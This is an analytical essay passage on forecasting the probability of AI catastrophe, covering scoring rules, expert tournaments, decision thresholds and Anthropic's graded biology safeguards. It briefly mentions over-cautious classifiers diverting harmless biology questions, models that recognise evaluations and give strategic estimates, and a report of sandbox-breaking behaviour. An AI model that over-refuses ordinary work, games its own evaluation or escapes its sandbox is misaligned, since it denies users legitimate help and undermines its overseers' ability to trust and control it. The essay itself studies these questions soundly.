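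Agreement with human experts is a weak standard because the experts disagree with each other. When Murray and colleagues tried simulated experts, the estimates closely matched those of one of two human groups. The simulated experts' estimates from two similar benchmarks differed by at most 3.6 percentage points, which shows that they were consistent but not that they were accurate. Five simulated experts run on the same language model may also make the same mistakes, as AI judges from different companies often do.

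The workshop paper also raises a concern about circularity, since the estimates would come from the same kind of system whose risk is being estimated. As models become more capable and better at recognizing evaluations, their estimates could become biased, or even strategic. This is a much more serious problem for estimating whether models like the one answering have hidden goals than for estimating how often ransomware succeeds, where it matters little.

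### Writing the missing scenarios

Experts, human or simulated, can only assign probabilities to routes to catastrophe that someone has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025) tries to identify more routes by combining scenario writing with insurance underwriting. Writers imagine catastrophes in detail, and underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be.

Adding scenarios should help a risk model include routes to catastrophe that would otherwise be given zero probability, but it doesn't make the probabilities more reliable. Underwriters learn from past claims, and no AI catastrophe has produced any. Their record with hurricanes or factory fires shows that they can price recurring events, much as a benchmark shows that a language model can predict scores like those it has seen.

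Each detail added to a scenario makes it easier to imagine but less probable, so the most vivid scenarios may get the most inflated estimates. Scenarios can also overlap. If two of them describe the same attack with different culprits, underwriters have to decide whether these are separate events before adding the probabilities, or they will count one catastrophe twice.

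## Judging forecasters who give a probability of AI catastrophe

Many forecasters weigh what they know and give a single figure, such as a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, rather than building an estimate from steps. People can check a weather forecaster's calibration by seeing whether it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Extinction by 2100 will either happen or not, so there is no frequency to compare with the 3%.

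### What calibration can mean for a single event

People who call such a forecaster well calibrated may mean that the forecaster has a good record on other questions. That is some reason to trust the forecaster, because Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, report growing evidence that people who forecast accurately tend to keep doing so. But their data come from a geopolitical tournament, and skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. Long-range records are also scarce. *Long range subjective probability* examines forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about changes in national borders and countries' nuclear status. These subjects were chosen because they change slowly and have known causes, which gave the forecasters a fair chance. The last questions took until 2022 to resolve.

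Calibration could also mean coherence, which is whether a person's probabilities fit together. Someone who gives a 2% chance of extinction from AI and a 1% chance of extinction from any cause has made a mistake, which we can identify without waiting until 2100. But coherence rules out very little, because a forecaster who says 50% and one who says one in a million can both be coherent.

A third meaning is agreement with other forecasters. The average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than most of the individual ones, but it keeps any error that everyone shares. Agreement is therefore weak evidence of accuracy when all the forecasters have read the same few arguments.

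The last is sensible updating, which means changing a forecast by the right amount when evidence arrives. Readers can check one part of this without knowing the outcome. A person's forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is, so someone who expects to give a higher probability next year should raise their forecast now.

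### Rewarding honest forecasts

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score from stating what they believe. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes the probability is q but reports p expects a penalty of:

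q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p²

The Brier score is proper, meaning that a forecaster's expected penalty is smallest when they state the probability they believe. A person who believes 20% and says so expects a penalty of 0.16, while stating 10% or 30% raises it to 0.17. The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a forecaster who gives zero to an event that then occurs receives an infinite penalty.

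The table shows the penalties for three forecasts of extinction by 2100.

| Forecast | Brier, no extinction | Brier, extinction | Log, no extinction | Log, extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.0009 | 0.94 | 0.030 | 3.5 |
| 0.38% | 0.00001 | 0.99 | 0.004 | 5.6 |
| 1 in a million | Almost 0 | 1.00 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |

If humanity survives, a forecast of 0.38% beats a forecast of 3% by less than 0.03 on either score. Survival is only 1.03 times as likely under the lower forecast, so even someone who waited until 2100 would learn almost nothing about which forecast was better. The scores would differ much more if humanity died out, but nobody would be left to calculate them.

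This also undermines the incentive to be honest. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of a manager who asks an adviser how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy when the quarter ends. A bankrupt firm couldn't pay, so the adviser does best by answering zero whatever the risk. Experts asked about a global catastrophe have the same reason to ignore that outcome, because they couldn't be paid if it happened.

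Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule still works if there is only some chance of checking the answer. For example, reviewers who forecast whether ten studies will replicate have a reason to be honest about all ten even if someone repeats only one of them. But this requires the chance of a check to be the same whichever way the answer turns out, and there is no chance of checking a forecast of extinction if extinction happens.

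### Scoring forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring is a way to score forecasts without knowing the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting people with strong forecasting records, dividing them into separate groups, and rewarding each person for coming close to the other group's median. If I expect the other group to work hard and report honestly, my best guess at their median is my own best guess at the truth.

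Rewarding forecasters only for agreeing with each other doesn't ensure careful forecasts. In the paper's example, three people estimate how many will die in pandemics over the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. Once they agree on any of these, nobody gains by changing their answer. They will reliably settle on the careful answer only if they know at least one of them will always do the work, and if everyone who does the work reaches the same answer.

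Karger and colleagues list four ways the method can fail. Forecasters may copy a bias they expect in the other group, leave out information that the others probably lack, be lazy, or cheat by coordinating with a friend in the other group. Lehmann illustrates the second problem with a game in which players win by giving a picture the same label, so a player who recognizes an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx". Large teams help with this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%.

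The researchers tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices about four weeks ahead. They promised one group prizes for accuracy, a second group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments), and a third group prizes awarded at random. The first two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both beat the third. On a second measure, based on each person's full range of estimates, the group rewarded for matching superforecasters did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

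Lehmann calls these results very promising but notes that the participants were predicting the answers of a separate panel of superforecasters, which they may have seen as a close substitute for the truth. This differs from two equal groups predicting each other's answers. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can check and concludes that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet.

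The experiment also used questions on which more research leads to better answers. On AI extinction, a forecaster who believes the risk is 5% but expects the other group to say 0.4% earns the most by answering 0.4%. Even professionals can easily confuse a prediction about a group with a belief about the world. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a white paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, asked experts what share of the panel would judge in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23%. The institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress and later corrected the wording. An expert could answer 23% because they see a 23% chance that the whole panel will say "rapid", or because they are sure that about a quarter of the panel will say it whatever happens.

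### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using forecasts of AI risk, though not to forecasting as research or for private decisions. They argue that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and that a probability carries no authority unless the forecaster can say where it came from. They see three possible sources for a probability.

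The first is past events. A car insurer's estimate might change by about 20% depending on which drivers it uses for comparison, which is accurate enough for pricing. Human extinction from AI has no suitable reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is a matter of degree, since choosing a class always takes judgement. But they think we can't learn from proposed comparisons, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

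A theory can make up for a lack of past events. No asteroid has caused human extinction, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, and physics relates the energy of an impact to how often impacts that large occur. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. The risk from AI depends on technology and government, for which there is no comparable theory.

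That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the reasons forecasters gave in a large tournament and found ordinary speculation, for example that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold. Nothing in those reasons suggested that the forecasters' hunches were better than anyone else's.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on other questions is not enough reason to trust their probability of AI catastrophe, just as a good record of predicting elections would not make someone believable about an alien landing. They add that scoring penalizes overestimates of rare events only slightly but underestimates severely, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the high end of their range.

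Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance of an event is equally likely to be one in a million or 1%. A proper scoring rule rewards them for reporting the average, about 0.5%, which is half the higher figure but about 5,000 times the lower one. Reporting 0.5% doesn't exaggerate the risk, because over many questions where those two chances were equally likely, about 0.5% of the events would happen.

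### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor use a hypothetical example to show how little overestimating small probabilities affects a forecaster's score. Two forecasters, F and G, answer different sets of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G gives 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that. They calculate that it would take about 100 million questions for F to have a 95% chance of a better logarithmic score than G, and about a trillion for a better Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect such a bias in practice.

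These totals are so large mainly because F and G answer different questions. The rest of the calculation here is a reworking of their example and does not appear in the essay. The number of questions needed is approximately:

N = 1.645² × V ÷ d²

where d is F's average lead per question, V is the variance of the difference between their scores on a question, and 1.645 is the value that corresponds to a 95% chance. With the logarithmic score, d is about 0.000025, because the two forecasters differ on only one question in 100, and then only slightly. If they answer different questions, V is 0.5. Almost all of that is luck, since one of them may simply have had more surprising outcomes. The formula then gives about 2 billion questions (the essay's 100 million leaves out constant factors).

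If the forecasters answer the same questions, luck in how those questions turn out affects them all. Their scores are identical on 99 questions out of 100, and V falls to about 0.000025.

| What F and G forecast | Questions needed, log score | Questions needed, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| The same questions | 108,000 | 80,000 |
| The same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

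The last two rows are rough because they depend on a few rare events happening. Still, the task is now possible, though laborious.

Judging between forecasters is easier still if they disagree more sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor begin with one forecaster who puts AI extinction at 1% and another who puts it at one in a million. Suppose the first also gave a 1% probability to each of 300 unrelated events, the second gave each one in a million, and none of the events happened. The chance of that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, if the first forecaster is right, and almost 100% if the second is, so the record favors the second by about 20 to 1. If exactly one of the 300 had happened, it would favor the first by about 500 to 1.

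So scores can expose people who exaggerate rare events. But forecasters of AI catastrophe don't have the 300 events this requires. If each year counted as one, they would need 300 years without a catastrophe, during which AI stayed the same. They could instead forecast dam failures, coups and bank collapses, which are plentiful. That would show whether someone tends to inflate small probabilities in general, and would soon expose anyone who never went below 1%. But a forecaster could be excellent on dams and still be wrong about AI by a factor of 1,000. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about reference classes therefore still holds, but their argument about scores adds little to it.

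### Two objections

In a personal reply to the essay, an employee of Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, argues that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, only in vaguer words. When Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, a reader can reasonably ask by how much. Numbers also show when opinion is shifting. Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, about two weeks before the invasion. Over the same period, Foreign Policy and Al Jazeera published articles predicting that Russia would not invade.

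In the reply's main example, a sceptic puts existential risk from AI at one in a million, and a worried person puts it at 10%. Both are asked about a cyberattack that uses AI to cut off US electricity for a day. The sceptic gives the attack a 1% chance and would raise the risk estimate to one in 1,000 if it happened. The worried person gives it an 80% chance and would move only to 10.2%. Such answers show where two people disagree and which events would bring them closer.

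Numerical estimates also make it possible to catch mistakes, such as one in the sceptic's forecast. The sceptic put today's risk at one in a million, but a 1% chance of moving to one in 1,000 contributes one in 100,000 to that risk, which is ten times the stated total. Nobody could have found this inconsistency if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely". The sceptic could fix it by raising the first estimate or by planning a smaller update, so finding the mistake does not establish the right number.

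The Ukraine example supports the reply less than it seems to, because forecasters could watch troops gather and learned within weeks whether they had been right. Narayanan and Kapoor are happy with forecasts of that sort and would like more of them about AI's abilities and economic effects.

The other objection, which a reader raised in a comment under the essay, is that if nobody can justify 3%, nobody can justify one in a million either. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate part of this in a footnote. They discuss only reasons why estimates might be too high, such as that people who believe AI is powerful are more likely to study it. They do so because high estimates are being used to argue for restrictions, and those who want restrictions must make the case. But who must make the case has no effect on the size of the risk, and rejecting every estimate would leave a government without an estimate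 rather than with a low one.

### What the tournament found

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Narayanan and Kapoor examined, remains the most thorough attempt to get good probability estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other risks. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win money both for accurate forecasts and for persuasive arguments. For questions about years after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say.

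The table gives median forecasts for 2100 reported by Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. "Best predictors" are the top fifth of each group by reciprocal score. Extinction includes the human population falling below 5,000.

| Group | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | AI causes extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| AI experts, best predictors | 3% | 0.24% |
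| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters, best predictors | 1.82% | 0.088% |

Individual forecasts differed much more than the medians did. The middle half of the AI experts put the probability of extinction between 0.25% and 12%, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to make out on a chart.

Among both superforecasters and AI experts, the people who best predicted others' answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. If people who are better at this are also more accurate forecasters, their low estimates deserve more weight. Hadshar thinks this is plausible but mentions another explanation. The superforecasters were better than the experts at predicting superforecasters' answers but not experts' answers, and superforecasters are a small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each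 other. The best predictors among the AI experts were only five people.

The superforecasters' medians pass a simple test of coherence. Their figures for deaths of more than 10% of humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and natural causes add up to 8%, and their separate figure for all causes was 9%. The general public failed a harder test in a survey described in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. People who answered in odds ("1 in...") gave a risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected the effect to be smaller among experts and superforecasters, but the tournament had not tested that. Even an effect a thousandth as large would exceed the gap between experts and superforecasters.

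Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's forecasts. They find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if people look for support for what they already think when there is no risk of being proved wrong. Two findings support the second explanation. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were.

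Other explanations are more innocent. The tournament closed a month before ChatGPT came out, and little new evidence about AI arrived while it was running. One participant said afterwards that written comment threads were a poor way to argue about such complex topics. Many experts also left early. A commenter on the institute's announcement put their dropout rate at 51%, compared with 19% among superforecasters.

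A survey after the tournament helps to locate the disagreement. It asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1%, and the experts' was 6%. Without that condition, the same people had put extinction from AI at 0.225% and 2%. So the ratio between the groups falls only from nine to six when both assume that AGI arrives, which means that most of the gap is not about whether it will. With the deadline moved to 2200, the figures become 3% and 7%. Much of the remaining dispute seems to be about how fast things would go wrong. (The survey did not say that AI had to be the cause, so the comparison is approximate.)

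In a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute project, concerned participants put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while sceptics put it at 0.12%. The participants searched for the questions resolving by 2030 that would most change their minds. The answer to one of the best questions they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

### The questions that have resolved

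By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and that both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, though not enough to beat the trend formula.

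Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three standard tests of AI models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
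| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results are far from independent, because faster progress in AI raised all of them. Treated as a single surprise, they are between two and four times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. Treating them as independent would raise that factor to about 65. The results are some reason to trust the experts more on how fast AI improves, but they are little evidence about whether capable AI would kill people, the question behind most of the disagreement. Both groups also made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating how cheap green hydrogen would become and how much carbon would be captured.

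The institute had hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose long-term forecasts to believe, but the correlations between that accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero.

This could mean that short-term forecasting skill is unrelated to skill at judging long-term risk, or that 38 questions are too few to measure skill. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) say a tournament might need 100 or more questions for reliable scores, and noise in the scores pushes any correlation towards zero. Many of the 38 questions also concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not occur, so a forecaster could do well by expecting nothing to change. Such a forecaster would appear skilled until a catastrophe happened. The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030.

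### Forecasts and surveys from 2026

The superforecasters seem to have learned from their mistakes about AI progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked both groups when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030, whereas in 2022 the superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts.

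In its next survey, in May and June, the panel estimated the risk of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. If progress up to 2030 is slow and AI is a capable assistant, the probability is 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work, it is 1%, 5% and 10%. An expert's overall estimate therefore depends heavily on how fast AI progresses up to 2030. That will be known within a few years, but it will not show whether 10% was the right figure for a world of rapid progress.

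The survey also asked about an outcome that forecasters may live to see, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it 70%. This question can test forecasters, but the two groups' answers are too close for the outcome to show which group is better.

Other surveys get higher numbers partly because of whom they ask. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the views of 59 people who attended a meeting on existential risk and answered in February 2026. Their median chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. The survey includes the caveat that people who work on these risks have mostly already decided that the risks are serious.

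| Group | Outcome by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, 2023 project | Existential catastrophe from AI | 0.12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 0.38% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 3% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 10% |
| Concerned group, 2023 project | Existential catastrophe from AI | 20% |
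| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 25% |

Some of this spread comes from differences in the outcomes being forecast. One of the safety leaders put extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment much more likely. Most of the spread comes from disagreement between forecasters, since people who answer the same question also give very different probabilities. The safety leaders' answers ran from 5% to 95%, a factor of 19. A commenter on that survey found in the 2022 tournament's data that the middle 90% of forecasts for AI extinction ran from about one in a million to 37%, a factor of nearly 400,000, even after leaving out seven people who had said exactly zero.

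How a survey divides up the question also matters. *Prioritizing risks from AI* describes a Delphi study in which 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk separately. For 18 of them, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe in the next five years above 10%, where a catastrophe meant over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or intangible harm on a similar scale. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be above 85%. The institute's panel judged a single event with a far lower threshold for deaths, and its answers imply a chance of roughly 16% by 2031. Both sets of answers can be right only if the 18 risks overlap almost completely or most of the expected catastrophes are intangible.

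## Acting on a predictor that has not been validated

A company or government may have to decide whether a model can go on sale before anyone knows how reliable its tests are. Waiting for a validated predictor still requires a choice, because the model must be either on sale or held back in the meantime. Decision theory has a rule for such cases, based on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### How likely a danger has to be

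Let p be the probability that a flagged model is dangerous, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Acting on the flag is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Ignoring the flag has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is therefore cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, a flag is worth acting on when the probability that it is right exceeds one half, which is Meehl and Rosen's condition for a test to reduce the number of errors. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. Suppose only 2% of flags are right and each false alarm does one unit of harm. Acting on 1,000 flags then causes 980 units of harm and prevents 20,000 by avoiding 20 misses, so the predictor is worth acting on even though 98% of its flags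 are wrong.

The rule assumes that acting removes the whole danger and has no downside when the alarm is true. If acting prevented only half the harm, the threshold would double to about 0.2%.

Nobody knows p for a flagged AI model, but a decision-maker only needs to know whether p is above or below the threshold. The table again uses the invented audit with a specificity of 95%, and shows the chance that a model is dangerous after each result.

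| Base rate | After a flag (sensitivity 90%) | After a pass (sensitivity 90%) | After a pass (sensitivity 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 0.0005% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 0.11% | 0.53% |

With a threshold of 0.1%, someone who accepts the base rate in the top row should release the model even if the audit flags it, and someone who accepts the one in the bottom row should hold it back even if it passes. The audit affects the decision only for base rates between roughly 1 in 18,000 and 1 in 100. If its sensitivity is 50%, the range shrinks to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 500. Two people whose estimates of the base rate differ tenfold can therefore agree on what to do, and it is worth checking whether they do before arguing about the estimates.

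### When the stakes are enormous

The threshold for acting falls as the stakes rise. If a miss means eight billion deaths and a false alarm is as bad as one death, the threshold is one in eight billion. Nobody can tell a probability of one in a billion from one in a trillion, so almost any guess would justify action. The audit would also be pointless. If someone starts with a probability of one in a million and the model passes a test with 99.9% sensitivity, the probability falls to about one in a billion, which is still eight times the threshold.

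Philosophers call this kind of problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth handing over a wallet. The same reasoning can support the opposite action. Delaying a model might allow a pandemic that the model would have helped to stop, or let a less careful company take the lead. Anyone who gives either outcome a one-in-a-billion chance of ending in extinction has an equally enormous reason to release the model. The decision then depends on which of two unmeasurable probabilities is larger.

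One reply to the charge of Pascal's mugging is that it is strongest against probabilities that are both tiny and unsupported. People insure their homes against fires that have well under a 1% chance each year, and fire records support that figure. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are poorly supported but mostly not tiny. Even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project had a median forecast of 0.12%, though for all AI rather than one model. This reply answers the mugging objection, but not Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that such numbers lack a justification.

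It is more practical to look for a response that makes sense across the whole range of plausible estimates. This is easier when there are more options than releasing a model or halting it. The next table uses invented costs, including 100,000 units for a catastrophe.

| Response | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Best choice once the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closer look by specialists | 1 | 20% | 0.005% |
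| Release to vetted users only | 50 | 70% | 0.1% |
| A halted release | 1,000 | 99% | 3.3% |

Each figure in the last column is the extra cost of moving to that response from the one above it, divided by the extra harm the move would prevent if the model were dangerous. Halting costs 950 units more than a vetted release and removes another 29% of the risk, worth 29,000 units, so it is the better choice only if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 3.3%. The vetted release is best between 0.1% and 3.3%, so two people whose estimates differ thirtyfold could still make the same choice.

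Graded responses only partly answer the objection. If a catastrophe were 1,000 times as harmful, halting would be the best response at any probability above about 0.003%. But graded responses let people react to a weak alarm with a mild measure, and a closer look may produce better evidence before anyone has to consider a more disruptive one.

Anthropic has used graded responses for biology. It released its most capable model of 2026 in two forms, Mythos for vetted users and Fable for everyone else. Fable has classifiers, which are small AI systems that flag risky requests. If a classifier flags a biology question, an older and weaker model answers it. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first diverted almost all biology queries to the weaker model. A reporter for Understanding AI who asked "What is protein?" was switched to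 that model.

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* quotes Anthropic's reason, that misuse in biology "could potentially be catastrophic". This reasoning has the form of the cost rule, but without numbers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz estimated in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable's safeguards together interrupted about 5% of ordinary queries. Mowshowitz argued that users should compare these interruptions with having only the weaker model, since Anthropic would not have released Mythos to everyone.

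Anthropic later reduced the false alarms, cutting diverted biology queries by about 85% in August 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a further cut of about 40% with Fable 5.2. If the two cuts compound, about 9% of the original diversions remain. Removing the rest without missing more real attempts may be difficult because, as Anthropic points out, sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

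### The ethics of a false alarm

The cost rule treats a false alarm as one harm among others, but a false alarm that leads to someone's detention may also be an injustice. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* (Roychowdhury and Adshead, 2014) distinguishes the two: losing one's liberty is a harm, and losing it because of a flawed assessment is also an injustice, much as it is unjust to try someone on misleading evidence.

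Roychowdhury and Adshead compare psychiatry with heart medicine. Only 13.5% of people with a positive result on an exercise test go on to have a cardiac event, and surgeons have to perform 53 bypass operations to prevent one death over five years. Buchanan's hospital would have to detain about five patients to prevent one violent act. Psychiatry appears to do better, but these figures compare violent acts with deaths, and preventing one killing would require far more detentions. The ethical difference is that a heart patient can refuse treatment and go home. Roychowdhury and Adshead also cite Walker's suggestion that detention on such uncertain predictions may be defensible only to prevent a kind of harm that the person has already done.

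Much of this objection does not apply to holding back an AI model, because nobody is locked up. This sets aside the unsettled question of whether AI systems have interests. A company's interest in selling a product is weaker than a person's right to liberty, and governments already expect drug makers to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. Walker's condition would make little sense here, since it would rule out any precaution against a catastrophe until one had happened.

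Delay can also harm people. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist argues that alarm about AI and biology could lead to harsh regulation and slow the discovery of new therapies. If a treatment arrives a year late, some patients may die who would have lived. Their deaths matter as much as any others, but they are easy to leave out of the calculation because nobody can identify the patients.

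The objection to detention applies most directly when a predictor singles out a person. A user whose conversation is flagged comes under suspicion but is probably innocent. Giving that user a weaker model's answer is a small burden. Closing the account or calling the police is a much larger one, and is hard to defend if only one flag in 10,000 is correct, as with the hypothetical monitor for attempts at mass murder. When the decision is about a model, the harm to users and patients should be counted as part of the harm of a false alarm. Fairness may rule out a response against a person even if weighing the expected harms would allow it.

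It also matters who each mistake harms. Roychowdhury and Adshead cite the psychiatrist Anthony Maden's observation that society tolerates false alarms about violence much more readily than misses. Staff face an inquiry after a miss, while a false alarm harms patients, so staff have a reason to be too cautious. An AI company has the opposite incentive, because a false alarm loses it sales, while a catastrophe would mostly harm outsiders.

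### Judgement without a formula

Psychiatrists often have to make decisions about patients without a usable probability. Many use structured professional judgement, in which a trained assessor works through a list of factors and reaches a conclusion without using a formula. The most widely used list, the HCR-20, has ten items on the patient's history, five on their current condition and five on how staff will manage the risk.

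The assessor gathers background information, rates each item as absent, partly present or present, and can add factors specific to the case. The assessor then explains in writing how the factors might combine to produce violence, with scenarios covering who is at risk, when, and how badly they might be hurt. Finally, the assessor rates the risk as low, medium or high and plans how to reduce it.

Roychowdhury and Adshead favor structured judgement. They cite a meta-analysis in which most tools, with or without a formula, had AUCs between 0.7 and 0.8, so assessors seem to lose little discrimination by working without a formula. They accept that structured judgement is not necessarily more reliable or valid than the alternatives, and their argument for it is mainly ethical. A patient can challenge a written explanation. The list of factors can include strengths and things that treatment might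 change, whereas some formulas use only fixed facts about the past. Formulas can also give perverse results. In one actuarial study, people who had killed a female reoffended less than those who had killed a male, so a formula could give a killer a lower risk score because the victim was female.

In *The HCR-20 and violence risk assessment* (2020), the psychiatrist Edward Silva reports that the only randomized trial of a structured judgement tool found no benefit. Other studies found that most items in such tools do not predict violence, and that random combinations of risk factors worked as well as the standard ones. Officials in England nevertheless require an HCR-20 every six months for patients in secure services, even those who have never been violent.

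Silva also argues that no outcome counts against the tool. If a patient kills someone, reviewers find that staff filled in the form badly, updated it late or ignored its advice, and if nothing happens, the assessment gets the credit. People find the scenarios persuasive because they like stories, which is no evidence that the scenarios are right. Silva would keep short structured assessments but stop sorting patients by risk of violence. England's guidance on self-harm already tells clinicians not to use risk scales to predict suicide.

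Assessors of convicted terrorists use structured judgement. Prisons in England and Wales, for example, use the Extremism Risk Guidance, a list of 22 factors. Few released terrorists commit another terrorist offence, so researchers have very few outcomes to check such a tool against. Structured judgement is attractive here because it doesn't require outcome data, but without that data nobody can show that it predicts anything. AI assessors can still adopt its better practices, such as asking the same questions about every model and writing down reasons that others can dispute.

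### What prevention hides

Acting on a prediction can hide whether it was right. Suppose a scale flags 100 of 1,000 patients as at high risk of violence. Without extra supervision, 30 of the 100 flagged patients (30%) and 45 of the other 900 (5%) would become violent, a sixfold difference in risk. If staff supervise the flagged patients closely and prevent two-thirds of the violence among them, only 10% become violent, and they appear only twice as dangerous as the rest. If staff prevented five-sixths of it, the two groups would have the same rate of violence and the scale would appear worthless.

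A halted model is the extreme case, because it never has an opportunity to do harm. The absence of a catastrophe is then consistent both with supporters' claim that the halt prevented one and with critics' claim that there was never any danger.

For minor harms, researchers can test a predictor by leaving a random share of flagged cases alone and comparing the results. Releasing a random share of AI models flagged as potentially catastrophic would be too dangerous. Running a predictor without acting on it is safer, but it also leaves people unprotected during the trial. Anthropic created similar conditions when it left its biological weapons filters off for 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If the company kept the chats, it could run the filters on them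 now and have experts check a sample of flagged and unflagged ones. That would measure the filters' errors on contractors' chats, which may be very different from the public's.

A blocked request also leaves evidence. WDBO reports that Anthropic found unnamed actors trying to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. Reviewers can read such requests and judge whether the alarm was reasonable, though they cannot know whether the requests would have led to a weapon.

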